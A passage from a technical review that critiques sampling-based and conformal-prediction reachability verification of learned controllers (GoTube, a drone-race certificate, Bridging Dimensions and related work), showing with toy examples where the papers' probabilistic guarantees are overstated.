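The manuscript and the published version also differ in what the tube has to cover. In the manuscript, the tool looks for an upper bound on the largest distance over the whole starting ball, while in the published version the maximum is over a finite set of starting points. Gruenbacher and colleagues also changed "stochastic" to "statistical" in the title, but the abstract still refers to all executions.

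How much weaker the narrower definition is depends on m. If the confidence stayed at 1−γ for every m, the claim would extend to the whole ball, because one could add starts until they lay arbitrarily close to every point of it, and the distance varies continuously between starts. If m is fixed, or if the confidence falls as m grows, the claim covers only the m starts.

The algorithm also checks that the probability reaches 1−γ separately at each time step, but the paper gives the same 1−γ as the confidence for the whole tube. With 100 steps at 99% each, the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole tube.

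In one experiment with a car model, the tubes of three other tools blew up after about 20 seconds, while GoTube's stayed narrow beyond 40 seconds. GoTube's run used 20,000 samples, took an hour and had a stated confidence of 99%. If the number of samples is fixed in advance, 20,000 independent samples are enough to claim, without a Lipschitz estimate, that at any one time step, with 99% confidence, at most 0.023% of the ball's surface leads to a distance above m.

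Later users have kept the strong wording. *TubeDAgger* (2025) uses GoTube to build a tube around the states that a learned expert policy visits, and describes the tube as a sequence of sets that "stochastically encapsulates all potential states" at a chosen confidence level.

### A sampled bound in a drone race

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampled divergence bound to decide when a drone may rely on a learned policy. The drone must overtake an opponent and pass through a gate first, without entering the air that the opponent pushes downwards. The twelve state variables are the positions and velocities of both drones in three dimensions. Where the method can't certify the learned policy, a slower planner based on a model of the drones takes over.

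An earlier method for the same race bounded the drift between runs with a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Smith and colleagues consider this too conservative and sample the drift instead. They draw a random nominal state and a random neighbour within a distance ρ of it, simulate both, and record the gap between the runs at each time step. The bound Δ_t is the largest gap at step t across N such pairs. To certify a nominal state, they simulate its run and reduce its safety margin at each step by the largest loss that a drift of Δ_t could cause. The state passes if the run still reaches the target safely with the reduced margins.

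The scenario theorem applies to each Δ_t separately, as a single fitted number. With 158 pairs, it gives 99.9% confidence that a new random pair exceeds Δ_t with probability at most 10%. The exact form of the theorem would need only 66 pairs. But the drone's certificate uses the bounds for 30 steps together, and the main theorem still states 10%, as if there were only one step. The union bound gives no guarantee here, because thirty probabilities of 10% sum to more than 100%. If the bounds are treated as 30 fitted numbers, 158 pairs limit the probability that a new pair exceeds any of them to about 30%. Lowering that to 10% would take 739 pairs by the simple formula. Recording one weighted maximum per run, as Cleaveland and colleagues do for time series, would achieve 10% with the original 158.

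The proof then treats the ball of radius Δ_t around the nominal run as an outer approximation of everything reachable from the neighbourhood, but the samples show only that most random pairs stay within Δ_t. The failing pairs may all come from the same tenth of nominal states, with every neighbour of those states breaking the bound.

The theorem is weaker than this step. It bounds the probability that a random pair consists of a certified nominal state and a neighbour from which the drone can't reach the target safely. This is a fraction claim, and it would be correct if its ε covered all 30 steps. Even then, if the method certifies a tenth of the nominal states, a bound of 10% allows every neighbour of a certified state to be unsafe.

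#### Replayed controls

The learned policy chooses a control from the current state, so two neighbouring drones receive different controls. To save computation, Smith and colleagues give the neighbour the controls that the policy chose for the nominal run, instead of running the policy on the neighbour.

If the cart started at 8 metres, replay would reuse the speeds of the run from 9 metres, which are 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 metres per second. The cart would end 12.5 centimetres from the wall, still one metre from the nominal run. Under its own feedback the gap shrinks to 12.5 centimetres, so here replay overestimates the gap, which is the safe direction. Suppose instead that a badly trained controller drives faster from closer starts, at 4.5 + 3·(9 − d). A cart at 8.9 metres then moves at 4.8 metres per second and reaches 4.1 metres after one second, while the nominal cart reaches 4.5. The gap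 is 40 centimetres, but replay underestimates it at 10 centimetres.

No confidence level covers this difference, because ε and β (the paper's letter for δ) both describe the random draw of pairs. Drawing more pairs would give a more accurate measurement of the replayed gap, but would not bring that gap closer to the real one.

The theorem still holds with this shortcut because its value function is the best result that any policy can achieve. A replayed run that arrives safely therefore proves that some controls work from the neighbour. In flight, however, the drone applies the learned policy to its own state, and the theorem does not guarantee that this is safe.

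In this experiment the replayed gap doesn't depend on the learned policy. The control is the drone's acceleration, so if two drones receive the same accelerations, the difference in their velocities stays constant and the difference in their positions changes linearly with time. After 30 steps of 0.1 seconds, their gap is at most 3.3 times what it was at the start. An engineer can prove this bound on paper, without ε or β, and it would also hold for a policy that swerves left from one state and right from its neighbour.

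#### Local checks and results

A second stage of the method avoids the replay. When the drone is outside the certified region, the tool takes the nearest point on the region's edge, draws 158 states from a ball around it, and runs a closed-loop simulation of the learned policy from each state. If any run fails, the tool shrinks the ball to exclude the nearest failure and draws a new batch. It accepts the ball after a batch without failures.

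Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for this whole loop to future work, but the repeated attempts add very little risk. A ball in which more than 10% of the states are bad passes a batch with probability below 0.9^158, about 6 in 100 million, so even over a thousand attempts the chance of accepting such a ball stays far below the allowed 0.1%. The same 158 clean runs support a bound of 4.3% on the share of bad states at 99.9% confidence. There is still a gap between a random state in the ball and the state the drone is actually in. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that both values of ε refer to the sampling distributions and not to the states the drone meets at run time.

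In simulations from 500 random starts, the combined controller reached the gate safely and ahead of the opponent more often than any of the alternatives, which included a planner with a safety filter, a reinforcement-learning policy with a safety filter, and the learned policy alone. This comparison measures the whole controller, including the fallback planner. Testing the certificate would require a count of failed runs from certified states, which the paper doesn't give. The average control step took 125.6 milliseconds to compute on a workstation, but the drone needs a new command every 100 milliseconds.

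### The cost of more samples

Taking more samples shrinks ε roughly in inverse proportion to their number, but it may not solve these problems, because ε measures missed probability and a collision depends on where the missed states are. If states are sampled uniformly from a ball in n dimensions, a smaller ball with a fraction h of the radius contains a share h^n of the probability. A missed share of 0.1% can therefore be a ball with 3% of the set's radius when there are two state variables, and 32% when there are six. In the drone's twelve dimensions, the 10% that Smith and colleagues allow could be a ball with 83% of the set's radius.

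A thin spike can reach further still, and so can a small region that the dynamics stretch. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which a small missed probability does imply a small missed distance:

- The starting set has no thin parts. At every point of its edge, a ball of some fixed radius fits inside the set and touches that point.
- The dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant L, so over a horizon T two runs separate by a factor of at most e^{LT}.
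- The sampling density is nowhere in the set below a fraction ρ of the uniform density.

Every neighbourhood of radius r in the reachable set then has probability at least ρ·2^{−n}·e^{−nLT}·(r/R)^n, where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. If an estimate misses less probability than this, every reachable state is within r of it. For six variables, uniform sampling, L·T = 1 and r equal to a tenth of R, this minimum probability is about 4 in 100 billion.

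The density condition is easy to violate without noticing. Liu and colleagues sampled starts from the same disk using three densities, one uniform and two that fall to zero at the edge, with powers of two and four. After a million samples, one estimator's average error was 0.007 for the uniform density, 0.06 for the power of two, and 0.18 for the power of four.

If the conditions hold and there are enough samples, then with confidence 1−δ every reachable state lies within r of a sampled endpoint. Inflating the endpoints by r therefore gives a worst-case claim that holds with the same confidence. Liu and colleagues prove how many samples are enough and, for the harder task described below, how many are necessary in the worst instance. The table uses uniform sampling, r = R/10, L·T = 1 and δ = 1%.

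| State variables | Radius of a ball holding 0.1% of the starting set | Necessary in the worst instance | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 R | 360 | 180,000 |
| 4 | 0.18 R | 67,000 | 3.7 billion |
| 6 | 0.32 R | 12.3 million | 61 trillion |
| 12 | 0.56 R | 78 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

For six variables, the necessary number is e^{nLT}·(R/r)^n / 2^{n+1} · ln(1/(2δ)), which is 403 × 1,000,000 / 128 × 3.91. The paper describes the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true of their dependence on r and on the horizon. But their constants differ by a factor that grows with the dimension, and at six variables the sufficient number is about five million times the necessary one.

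The proof of the lower bound uses a specific construction, which limits what one can conclude from it. Liu and colleagues compare two balls, each with a small hole in a different place, and the dynamics expand both by e^{LT}. Samples from one ball can't be distinguished from samples from the other until one lands where the other ball has its hole, which happens about once in 6.3 million draws in the six-variable example. With too few samples, every estimator misplaces the hole too often in at least one of the two cases.

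An estimate that misplaces a hole leaves out reachable states and also includes unreachable ones. An estimate that fills both holes contains every reachable state in either case, so it is safe to use, although a safety check that uses it will return "unknown" if an obstacle sits in the hole. The 12.3 million samples are therefore needed for an estimate that both covers the reachable set and follows it closely. That number is also a worst case over all systems that meet the conditions, and a system whose runs converge, as the cart's do, can need far fewer.

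The bound assumes independent samples, so it doesn't cover adaptive methods, which choose each new starting state based on earlier results. Liu and colleagues tested one such method on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, which have four, six and eight state variables. It outperformed uniform sampling on all three arms, but the error fell more slowly for both methods as joints were added. Based on the fitted trends, halving the error for the two-joint arm takes about 12 times as many samples with uniform sampling and 7 times as many with the adaptive method. For the four-joint arm, it takes about 65 times as many with uniform sampling and 23 times as many with the adaptive method.

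The conditions depend on a limit on how fast runs can separate, which DryVR, GoTube and the drone method estimate from samples. Engineers who can prove such a limit can replace random sampling with a regular grid of starting states, which takes fewer simulations. If the starting set is a six-dimensional ball, a grid of about nine billion starts puts a simulated endpoint within r of every reachable state, while the theorem requires 61 trillion random samples. The grid's guarantee also has no failure probability δ.

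## A camera-based controller verified through a smaller one

The drone method measured how far two runs of the same system drift apart. A sampled gap can also link a controller small enough for a sound verifier to one that is far too large, as camera-based controllers usually are. Verifiers such as ReachNN push a set of states through the network, but a camera-based network takes images as input, and engineers rarely have a formula that gives the image for each state. Even with such a formula, every image layer adds overapproximation error, according to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), so the reachable sets are loose.

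In *Bridging Dimensions* (2023, presented at the Formal Methods symposium in 2024), Geng, Dutta and Ruchkin avoid running a verifier on the camera-based network. They train a small network that reads the state directly to imitate the camera-based one, and compute a sound tube for the small network. They then run both controllers from the same random starts, derive a conformal bound on the distance between the paired runs, and inflate the tube by that bound. The paper's theorems are stronger than the sampled runs can support.

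### The small controller and its tube

The method was designed for controllers with thousands of inputs. Geng and colleagues test it on three simulated systems, which are a pendulum with two state variables, a car that must climb out of a valley, also with two, and a cart that balances a pole, with four. The camera-based controllers take a 64 × 64 image and a velocity as input and have 10 to 12 convolutional layers. The small controllers have two layers of 20 neurons.

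The method assumes that each state produces exactly one image. The proof needs no model of the camera, but the engineers must know the true state behind every image they use for training and calibration. A simulator meets both conditions. On a real road, the same position gives different images in rain and in sunshine, and the results don't cover that variation.

To train a small controller, Geng and colleagues run the camera-based controller from random starts and record the state and command at every step. The small network must reproduce these commands while keeping a low Lipschitz constant, because a steep network widens the tube. Each training step computes one direction that improves the imitation and one that flattens the network. If they agree, the step goes midway between them. If they conflict, the step follows the imitation direction minus the part that would make the network steeper.

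One small controller often can't imitate the large one everywhere. Where the gap stays above a chosen threshold, the procedure splits the region and trains a separate controller on each part. Where the gap is small but the tube misses the goal, it requires a lower Lipschitz constant. The final versions use four small controllers for the pendulum and the cartpole, and ten for the mountain car. The training samples are used only to produce candidate controllers, so a poor imitation leads to a large measured gap and a wide tube, but not to a false verdict.

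The tubes come from POLAR, a verifier that describes each quantity in the loop as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the error. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) propagates this pair through the network layer by layer, replacing each neuron's activation function with a polynomial and widening the interval by a proven bound on the resulting error. Because an activation function has a single input, a short row of points is enough to bound its error, whereas ReachNN needs a grid over all state variables. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, POLAR covered 50 control steps in 21 minutes, while Verisig 2.0, an earlier tool, needed more than five hours for the first three.

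### Sixty paired runs per region

For calibration, Geng and colleagues divide the starting set into 64 regions for the pendulum, 72 for the mountain car and 625 for the cartpole. In each region they draw 60 random starts and run both controllers from each one. Each start's score is the largest distance between the two runs at any time step. With α = 5%, the conformal rank is ⌈61 × 0.95⌉ = 58, so the bound b is the 58th smallest of the 60 scores. They chose 60 because it is fairly small but still keeps the bound below the largest score.

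They then enlarge the small controller's tube by b at every time step. The enlarged tube is sound for any start whose gap is at most b, as with the 34-centimetre limit for the halving cart.

The method gives a verdict for each cell, and cells are much smaller than the calibration regions. The pendulum's starts fill a square of side 2, its regions are 0.25 wide, and its cells are 0.01 wide, so each region contains 625 cells. For each cell, the method computes a tube, inflates it by the region's b, and returns "safe" if the inflated set at the last time step lies inside the goal set. "Safe" here means that the run ends in the goal set. Otherwise the method returns "unsafe", although "unknown" would be more accurate.

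These verdicts depend only on the last step, so the score could have been the gap at that step alone. That gap is never larger than the maximum over the whole run, so the same 60 pairs would have given a bound at least as tight.

To check the verdicts, Geng and colleagues simulate ten runs of the camera-based controller from random starts in each cell and call the cell truly safe if all ten reach the goal. The true positive rate is the share of truly safe cells that the method declares safe. Precision is the share of cells declared safe that are truly safe. Their baseline applies conformal prediction directly to runs of the camera-based controller, with the same regions and data but no small controller. The table gives the true positive rate, then the precision, in percent.

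| System | Conformal prediction alone | Trajectory gap, one small controller | Trajectory gap, several | Command gap, one small controller | Command gap, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6 / 99.98 | 46.6 / 98.8 | 79.4 / 99.85 | 6.0 / 100 | 40.5 / 99.97 |
| Mountain car | 46.9 / 99.2 | 72.2 / 96.2 | 72.1 / 97.9 | 10.5 / 99.99 | 26.6 / 100 |
| Cartpole | 67.0 / 100 | 72.3 / 99.99 | 74.5 / 100 | 65.5 / 100 | 72.4 / 100 |

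With several small controllers and the trajectory gap, the method finds more of the safe cells than the baseline on all three systems, including about 50% more on the mountain car. In practice, the sound tube gives more "safe" verdicts, but it doesn't make the guarantee stronger, because both methods rest on the same kind of conformal guarantee.

The method also becomes more conservative when the images get worse. Geng and colleagues added random noise to the pendulum's state before generating each image. At the higher of two noise levels, the true positive rate of the trajectory method fell from 79% to 53%, and the share of cells declared safe that were actually unsafe was zero to the four decimals reported.

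### From a random start to every start

The conformal lemma concerns one new start drawn from the same distribution as the calibration starts. Theorem 1 concerns the whole reachable tube of the camera-controlled system, and Theorem 3 concerns the whole set of starts that the method classifies as safe. All three use the same 95% figure. In the table, S is the draw of calibration runs, x is a new random start, and b is the bound computed from S.

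| Claim | Written out | True probability in the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal lemma | Pr_{S,x}( gap from x ≤ b ) ≥ 95% | 95.1% |
| Theorem 1 | Pr_S( for every start, the run stays in the inflated tube ) ≥ 95% | 0% |
| Theorem 3 | Pr_S( every start declared safe reaches the goal ) ≥ 95% | 12% |

The toy example has one state variable and one time step. Starting states are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The small controller sends every state to 0, and the real controller leaves the state where it is. The gap from a starting state x is therefore x, and b is the 58th smallest of 60 uniform draws. The small controller's reachable set is the single point 0, and inflating it by b gives the interval from −b to b.

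A new random start lies below b with probability 58/61, about 95.1%, as the lemma guarantees. But the real system can reach every state from 0 to 1, and b is below 1 in every calibration draw, so the inflated set never contains the whole reachable set.

For Theorem 3, suppose the goal is to end within 0.98 of zero. If b is at most 0.98, the method declares every start safe, although starts above 0.98 miss the goal. This happens whenever at most two of the 60 calibration starts lie above 0.98, which has probability 88%. In the other 12% of draws, the method declares no start safe, and the theorem's statement holds only in those draws.

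This can happen even when the small controller imitates well. Suppose the two controllers agree exactly except in a band containing 2% of the starts, where low sun blinds the camera and the real system misses the goal. With the same probability of 88%, at most two calibration starts fall in the band, and the method discards their gaps because it uses only the 58th smallest. The resulting bound is zero, and the method applies it to every start, including those in the band.

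The discarded runs raise a problem for Theorem 1 even without a toy example. Unless there are ties, two of the 60 calibration gaps in every region exceed b, so the engineers have two starts in each region for which the premise "the gap is at most b" is false. These runs may still stay inside the inflated tube, because the tube surrounds the small controller's runs from all starts and may have room to spare, but the method doesn't show that it has room. The engineers could at least check whether any calibration run misses the goal and, if so, withhold the "safe" verdict from its cell.

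The proof of Theorem 1, in the appendix, correctly begins with a new start whose gap is within the bound with probability 95%. It then moves to the whole set with the remark that "the reachable set containing all trajectories will satisfy this confidence, too". That step doesn't hold, because a claim about the whole set fails if any single start does. The 95% is an average over starts, so some starts can fail almost every time. In the toy example, the bound covers a start at 0.5 in practically every calibration, but one at 0.99 in only about 2% of them.

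The experiments also contradict Theorem 3. If it were true, every declared cell would be safe in at least 95% of calibration draws, and precision in those draws would be 100%. The method's four variants were tested on three systems, and precision was below 100% in seven of the twelve results. In each of those seven, at least one declared cell contained a simulated run that missed the goal. The twelve results share some data, but a 5% failure rate does not plausibly account for seven failures.

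*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, a later paper that shares two authors with the earlier one, states a guarantee of this type in the correct form. Its Theorem 4.2 gives a lower bound on the probability that one run, from a random start and under random camera errors, stays in the computed sets at every time step. The proof uses the fact that this run can leave the sets at a given step only if an error exceeded its limit at that step or earlier, which happens with probability at most α. The theorem treats the error limits as fixed, so if they come from conformal prediction, the probability must also average over the calibration data.

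### One region, then sixty-four

Even the claim about a random start needs care when it concerns one region. The 95.1% is marginal, so the bound actually computed for a region may cover less. By the Beta law, coverage is below 95% with the probability that at most two of 60 runs exceed the true 95% point:

0.95^60 + 60 · 0.05 · 0.95^59 + 1,770 · 0.05² · 0.95^58 ≈ 0.046 + 0.145 + 0.226 ≈ 42%.

On average, about 27 of the pendulum's 64 regions have a bound that covers less than 95% of their starts. Each region has a 5.3% chance of coverage below 90%, so three or four such regions are likely, and the chance of having none is about 3%. About 33 of the cartpole's 625 regions would fall below 90%.

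Geng and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to several regions in Theorem 4, but the proof contains a separate error. They assign a probability of 95% to the union of the events "the tube is contained in region 1", "the tube is contained in region 2" and so on. That union occurs if containment holds in at least one region, but the theorem requires it in all of them. Even if containment did hold with probability 95% in each region, independent calibrations would give a probability of 0.95^64, about 4%, that it holds in all 64. In the proof of Theorem 3, they similarly argue that the verification regions are independent and keep the 95%, whereas independence would multiply the probabilities. The verdicts aren't independent anyway, since all 625 pendulum cells in a region share one bound.

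The method gives a verdict on each of a region's 625 cells, but its 60 calibration starts can fall in at most 60 of them. It therefore never runs the camera-based controller from at least 90% of the cells before judging them. A bound that covers exactly 95% of the region leaves out starts with a total area of about 31 cells. Those starts could fill 31 whole cells, and every run from those cells could then miss the goal even though the method declares them safe. They could also be spread over all 625 cells, so that every cell contains some uncovered starts.

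The ratio of 625 applies only to the pendulum. The reported numbers of tube computations imply about 190 cells per region for the mountain car and 80 for the cartpole, but the stated grid steps imply a tenth as many. The sample counts are also inconsistent. Sixty runs in each of the cartpole's 625 regions would total 37,500, but the paper reports 76,800.

### Precision and α

Geng and colleagues write that α controls precision and that α = 5% sets a minimum precision of 95%. Ruchkin and Geng (2024) repeat this link in *Bridging Dimensions*, a poster on the same work. But α limits the share of all starts whose gap exceeds the bound, while precision concerns only the declared cells.

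On the pendulum, about 36% of the cells are truly safe, and the best variant declares about 28.5% of all cells safe. The failure rate among starts declared safe can reach 5/28.5, or about 17.5%, by the selection rule for confidence levels. With one small controller and the command gap, the method declares only about 2% of the cells safe, and all of them could be unsafe without violating the conformal guarantee.

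Precision reflects the share of starts that miss the goal even less directly when it counts cells instead of starts. Suppose the method declares every cell safe, and 5% of the starts in each cell miss the goal. The probability that ten random runs from a cell include at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Precision would then be about 60%, although only 5% of the starts miss the goal.

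The measured precision is much higher because a run that exceeds its bound often still reaches the goal. This is true of these three systems, but α does not guarantee it for others. The table's precision of 96.2% for the mountain car with one small controller and the trajectory gap is also doubtful. The reported true positive rate, true negative rate and ratio of safe to unsafe cells together give 94.8%, just below the supposed minimum.

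The label "truly safe" is a statistical estimate based on ten test runs per cell. If 5% of a cell's starting states miss the goal, all ten runs succeed about 60% of the time. Some cells counted as correct verdicts may therefore contain starting states that miss the goal, and adding more runs per cell could only lower the measured precision or leave it unchanged.

### Which gap between commands the tube needs

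The second way to inflate the tube compares the two controllers' commands instead of their trajectories. Geng and colleagues compute a conformal bound on the difference between the commands over the whole run. At every step, they widen the interval in POLAR's description of the small controller's command by this bound, then propagate the result through the system's dynamics.

The paper gives two versions of this gap. The formal definition compares commands along two separate runs from the same initial state, so each controller reacts to its own state. Algorithm 5, which computes the bound, evaluates both controllers at the state reached by the camera-controlled run. The two versions can differ considerably once the runs drift apart.

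The halving cart shows that the two ways of measuring the command gap can give different results. Suppose the small controller commands half the distance in metres per second, and the camera-based controller always commands 0.1 less than the small controller does at the same step of the small controller's own run. From 9 metres, the first cart reaches 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 metres, and the second reaches 4.6, 2.45 and 1.425. The command gap between the two runs is 0.1 at every step. At the second cart's own states, the gap is 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.2, because the small controller commands a higher speed when the cart is farther from the wall.

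| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real distance between the two carts | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
| Tube radius with POLAR's arithmetic, command gap 0.1 | 0.1 m | 0.25 m | 0.475 m |
| Tube radius if the tool links command and state exactly, command gap 0.1 | 0.1 m | 0.15 m | 0.175 m |
| The same exact tool, command gap 0.2 | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.35 m |

POLAR's arithmetic keeps the distance as a polynomial in the start plus an interval of radius r, and the command as half that polynomial plus an interval of radius r/2 + 0.1. When it subtracts the command from the distance, it treats the two intervals as unrelated, so their radii add up. The resulting tube is wide enough to contain the real cart. A more exact tool would account for a cart farther from the wall getting a higher command, and the radius of the difference would be only r/2 + 0.1. This narrower tube contains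 the real cart throughout with the gap at the shared state, but only for the first two seconds with the gap between separate runs.

The argument also works for other systems. POLAR's inflated tube contains the small controller's own run, since a command difference of zero is always allowed. The small controller's command in that run therefore lies in the range that POLAR computes before widening, and the real command lies within the measured gap of it. If the gap is instead measured with both controllers at the same state, the small controller's command is still in that range because the real state lies in the tube. Either way, the real run stays inside POLAR's tube, provided the gap bound holds for that run at every step.

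The calculation described in the proof of Theorem 2 is different, and there the choice of gap does matter. The limits on the small controller's commands come from the tube before inflation. The small controller's own run stays in that tube, so the gap between separate runs fits these limits. The gap at the shared state does not, because the camera-controlled run may leave the tube, and the small controller could issue commands outside the limits there. For their implementation, Geng and colleagues describe combining Algorithm 5 with a widened interval that POLAR carries forward. This combination is valid for each run that respects the bound.

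Theorem 2 still fails because it claims containment for the whole reachable tube. Like the trajectory bound, the command bound covers a random start with probability 95%, and the controller may issue any command on trajectories from the remaining starts.

The cart example also suggests why the command gap gives fewer "safe" verdicts. With the trajectory gap, the tube grows by the measured 0.3 metres. With the command gap, the allowance at each step carries into the next, and the radius reaches 0.475 metres after three seconds. On the pendulum, with 30 steps, verification finds 40% of the safe cells using the command gap and 79% using the trajectory gap.

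### The claim that the samples support

For the pendulum, the method's bounds on the trajectory gap support this claim: "If we draw a start uniformly from the starting set, the probability that the method declares its cell safe and the simulated camera-controlled pendulum still misses the goal is at most 5%. This marginal probability averages over the calibration runs and the start." The claim holds because a start in a cell declared safe can miss the goal only if its trajectory gap exceeds the bound for its region. The claim covers only the simulated pendulum because one renderer produced all the images.

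The guarantee also needs bounds from fresh calibration runs. The training procedure retrains and recomputes the bound until it is small enough, so the accepted bound may be small partly by luck. A final calibration after training removes this selection effect.

The same 60 runs per region also support claims about the bounds actually computed. With 99% confidence, the inflated tube in every one of the 64 regions contains the runs from at least 79% of that region's starts. The claim is stronger for the starting set as a whole, because sampling luck averages out across regions. With more than 99% confidence, the tubes contain the runs from at least 94% of all starts.

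Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every region requires more runs. If the bound is the largest of n gaps, 0.95^n must be at most 0.01/64 for the claim to hold in all 64 regions with 99% confidence. This gives n = 171 paired runs per region, or 10,944 in total instead of 3,840. The mountain car requires 174 per region, and the cartpole requires 216 per region, or 135,000 in total.

Using the largest gap makes the tubes wider, since the largest of 171 gaps covers 99.4% of starts on average when only 95% is required. With 1,000 runs per region, the engineers can make the same claim using the 974th smallest gap, which covers about 97.3% on average.

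The simulations that Geng and colleagues ran to check their verdicts are more informative than the calibration. On the pendulum, they simulated ten runs in each of 40,000 cells, and about 114,000 of those runs were in cells that the best variant declared safe. A precision of 99.85% means that about 17 declared cells contained a failure, so at most about 170 of those runs missed the goal. It follows, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.2% of the declared starts are unsafe, which is far stronger than anything that follows from α. A team that can run this many simulations should test the declared cells directly and report that number. The conformal bound is more useful when each camera-controlled run takes a lot of time or resources.

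No number of runs is enough to establish Theorem 1. In the toy example, the largest gap observed is below 1 however many runs are sampled, so the inflated set always misses some reachable states. Covering every start would require a proven bound on the gap between the two controllers, which would in turn require a usable description of how states turn into images.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge part of this when discussing limitations, writing that sampling from a fixed distribution "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification". They suggest closing the gap with a solver that compares the two networks exhaustively, which the 2024 poster still lists as future work. But their theorems are still worded as exhaustive guarantees, with only a probability added.

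## Perception errors and other assumptions checked only statistically

Engineers can also keep a vision system's real controller in the proof by splitting the loop at a different place. Many robots have a perception network that turns an image or a laser scan into a few numbers, such as a position, and a small controller that reads only those numbers. The verifier then needs a limit on how far the estimated position can be from the true one, instead of a model of the camera. It proves a statement such as "if the position error stays below b, the system is safe", and sampled runs have to support the condition that the error stays below b.

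Suppose the cart estimates its distance with a camera and still sets its speed to half the estimate. An error of v metres then shifts its next position by v/2. If the error can reach 1.2 metres at any distance, the tube for starts between 8 and 10 metres spans 3.4 to 5.6 metres after one second, 1.1 to 3.4 after two, and −0.05 to 2.3 after three, so the verdict is "unknown". But cameras often measure more accurately at close range. If the error is at most 1.2 metres beyond 6 metres and at most 0.1 metres closer in, the interval after three seconds shrinks to 0.78 to 1.48 metres, and the cart is safe.

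### Error limits that vary with the state

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* obtains such limits from recorded runs. The method divides the state space into boxes and gives each box i its own error limit η_i. The verifier, Verisig, widens the perceived value by η_i whenever the computed set lies in box i. If the set crosses a boundary, Verisig follows each part as a separate branch.

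To find η_i, the researchers record the true state and the estimate at every step of complete closed-loop runs. A run's score for box i is its largest estimation error while the true state is inside the box, and η_i is the conformal bound on that score at level 1−α_i. The probability that a new run's error exceeds η_i at some step inside box i is therefore at most α_i. α is divided only among the boxes, because each score is already a maximum over steps. The shares α_i add up to α, so by the union bound a new run exceeds at least one of the limits with probability at most α.

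Dividing α among boxes instead of time steps saves a lot of data. With α = 5% and seven boxes, each box gets α_i = 0.71%, and a finite limit needs 139 runs that pass through the box. Dividing the 5% among 90 time steps would require 1,799 runs, more than the 1,500 that the researchers used for calibration. Boxes that few runs visit add some slack. If a box's scores come only from runs that enter it, and one run in five does, at most α_i/5 of all runs break its limit.

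A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries and the shares α_i using 500 separate runs. It favours small limits in boxes that runs visit often, and it gives early steps more weight because their errors grow over the rest of the run. A bad choice only makes the tube wider, since the limits come from fresh data.

The final theorem, already cited for its correct wording, concerns one new run:

Pr( the state lies in the computed set X_k at every step k ) ≥ 1−α.

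The probability averages over the calibration runs as well as the start and the perception errors. With 1,500 calibration runs, the coverage of the limits computed from one particular set of runs is usually within one or two percentage points of the average.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems, with a target of 95%. In the first, a convolutional network estimates the mountain car's position from a 400 × 600 image. In the second, a tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using laser scans. They compared the method with that of Cleaveland and colleagues, whose limits vary with time instead of state. The table shows the smallest tube from each method. For the mountain car, the tube's size is the sum of its widths over all steps.

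| System | Error limits | Size of tube | Closest approach to a wall | Test runs within all limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 7 boxes | 4.36 | – | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain car | by time step | 5.51 | – | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car | 9 boxes | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car | by time step | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 94.6% | 196 h |

On the mountain car, the tube is 21% smaller than the competitor's but takes five times as long to compute, and with only two boxes it is much larger. On the racing car, the area shrinks by half a percent and the verified distance to the wall grows by about a centimetre. The paper describes the sets as significantly smaller in both studies, but that description fits only the mountain car.

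Some of the computing time comes from branching. The racing car's controller steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of an error, so the tool must follow both commands whenever the computed set allows both signs. The researchers group branches with similar sets and replace each group with one set that encloses it, which keeps the proof valid. With at most 25 branches per step, the tool takes 49 hours to prove that the car stays at least 9 cm from the wall. A limit of 100 branches raises the proved distance to 20.95 cm and takes 109 hours. A limit of 500 takes 336 hours and proves the same distance as 100.

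### Which runs the calibration represents

The theorem requires calibration runs that visit states in the same way as later runs. The calibration runs here do, because they use the same controller, perception network and distribution of starts as the run in the theorem. If a perception error pushes the car off course and the next images are harder to read, the calibration runs include that effect too.

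Calibrating on separate images would lose this. The racing car's perception network was trained on about three million scans taken on a grid of positions and headings. Fresh scans from a similar grid would bound the share of bad positions but, as with the barrier certificates, not the share of runs that pass through them. Pooling the steps of recorded runs would not help either, because the mountain car's roughly 135,000 errors still come from only 1,500 runs.

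Any change to the loop ends the match, even if engineers don't retrain the controller. For example, the racing car drives at a fixed throttle, and at a higher one it would pass through different positions in the corner, where the scans may be harder to interpret.

The paper also describes its mountain car study as a test under distribution shift. The perception network was trained on sharp images at several contrast levels, and the researchers then blurred the images in all 4,000 recorded runs, including those used for calibration. The shift is therefore between training and calibration, which conformal prediction allows. The theorem doesn't apply to a shift that first appears after calibration, such as fog.

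### A surrogate model with an allowance for shift

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh try to cover changes of this kind in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024). They treat the whole loop as a black box that a simulator can run. They train a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the entire trajectory from its starting state, with one output for each state variable at each time step. A verifier then computes a set that contains the surrogate's predictions for all permitted starting states.

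The surrogate is deterministic and the simulator has random noise, so the two always differ somewhat. The researchers record the largest weighted difference from the prediction in each fresh simulated run, compute a conformal bound from these values, and enlarge the surrogate's set by that bound. They train the surrogate to reduce a high quantile of the differences instead of the average squared error, because a few large differences determine the bound.

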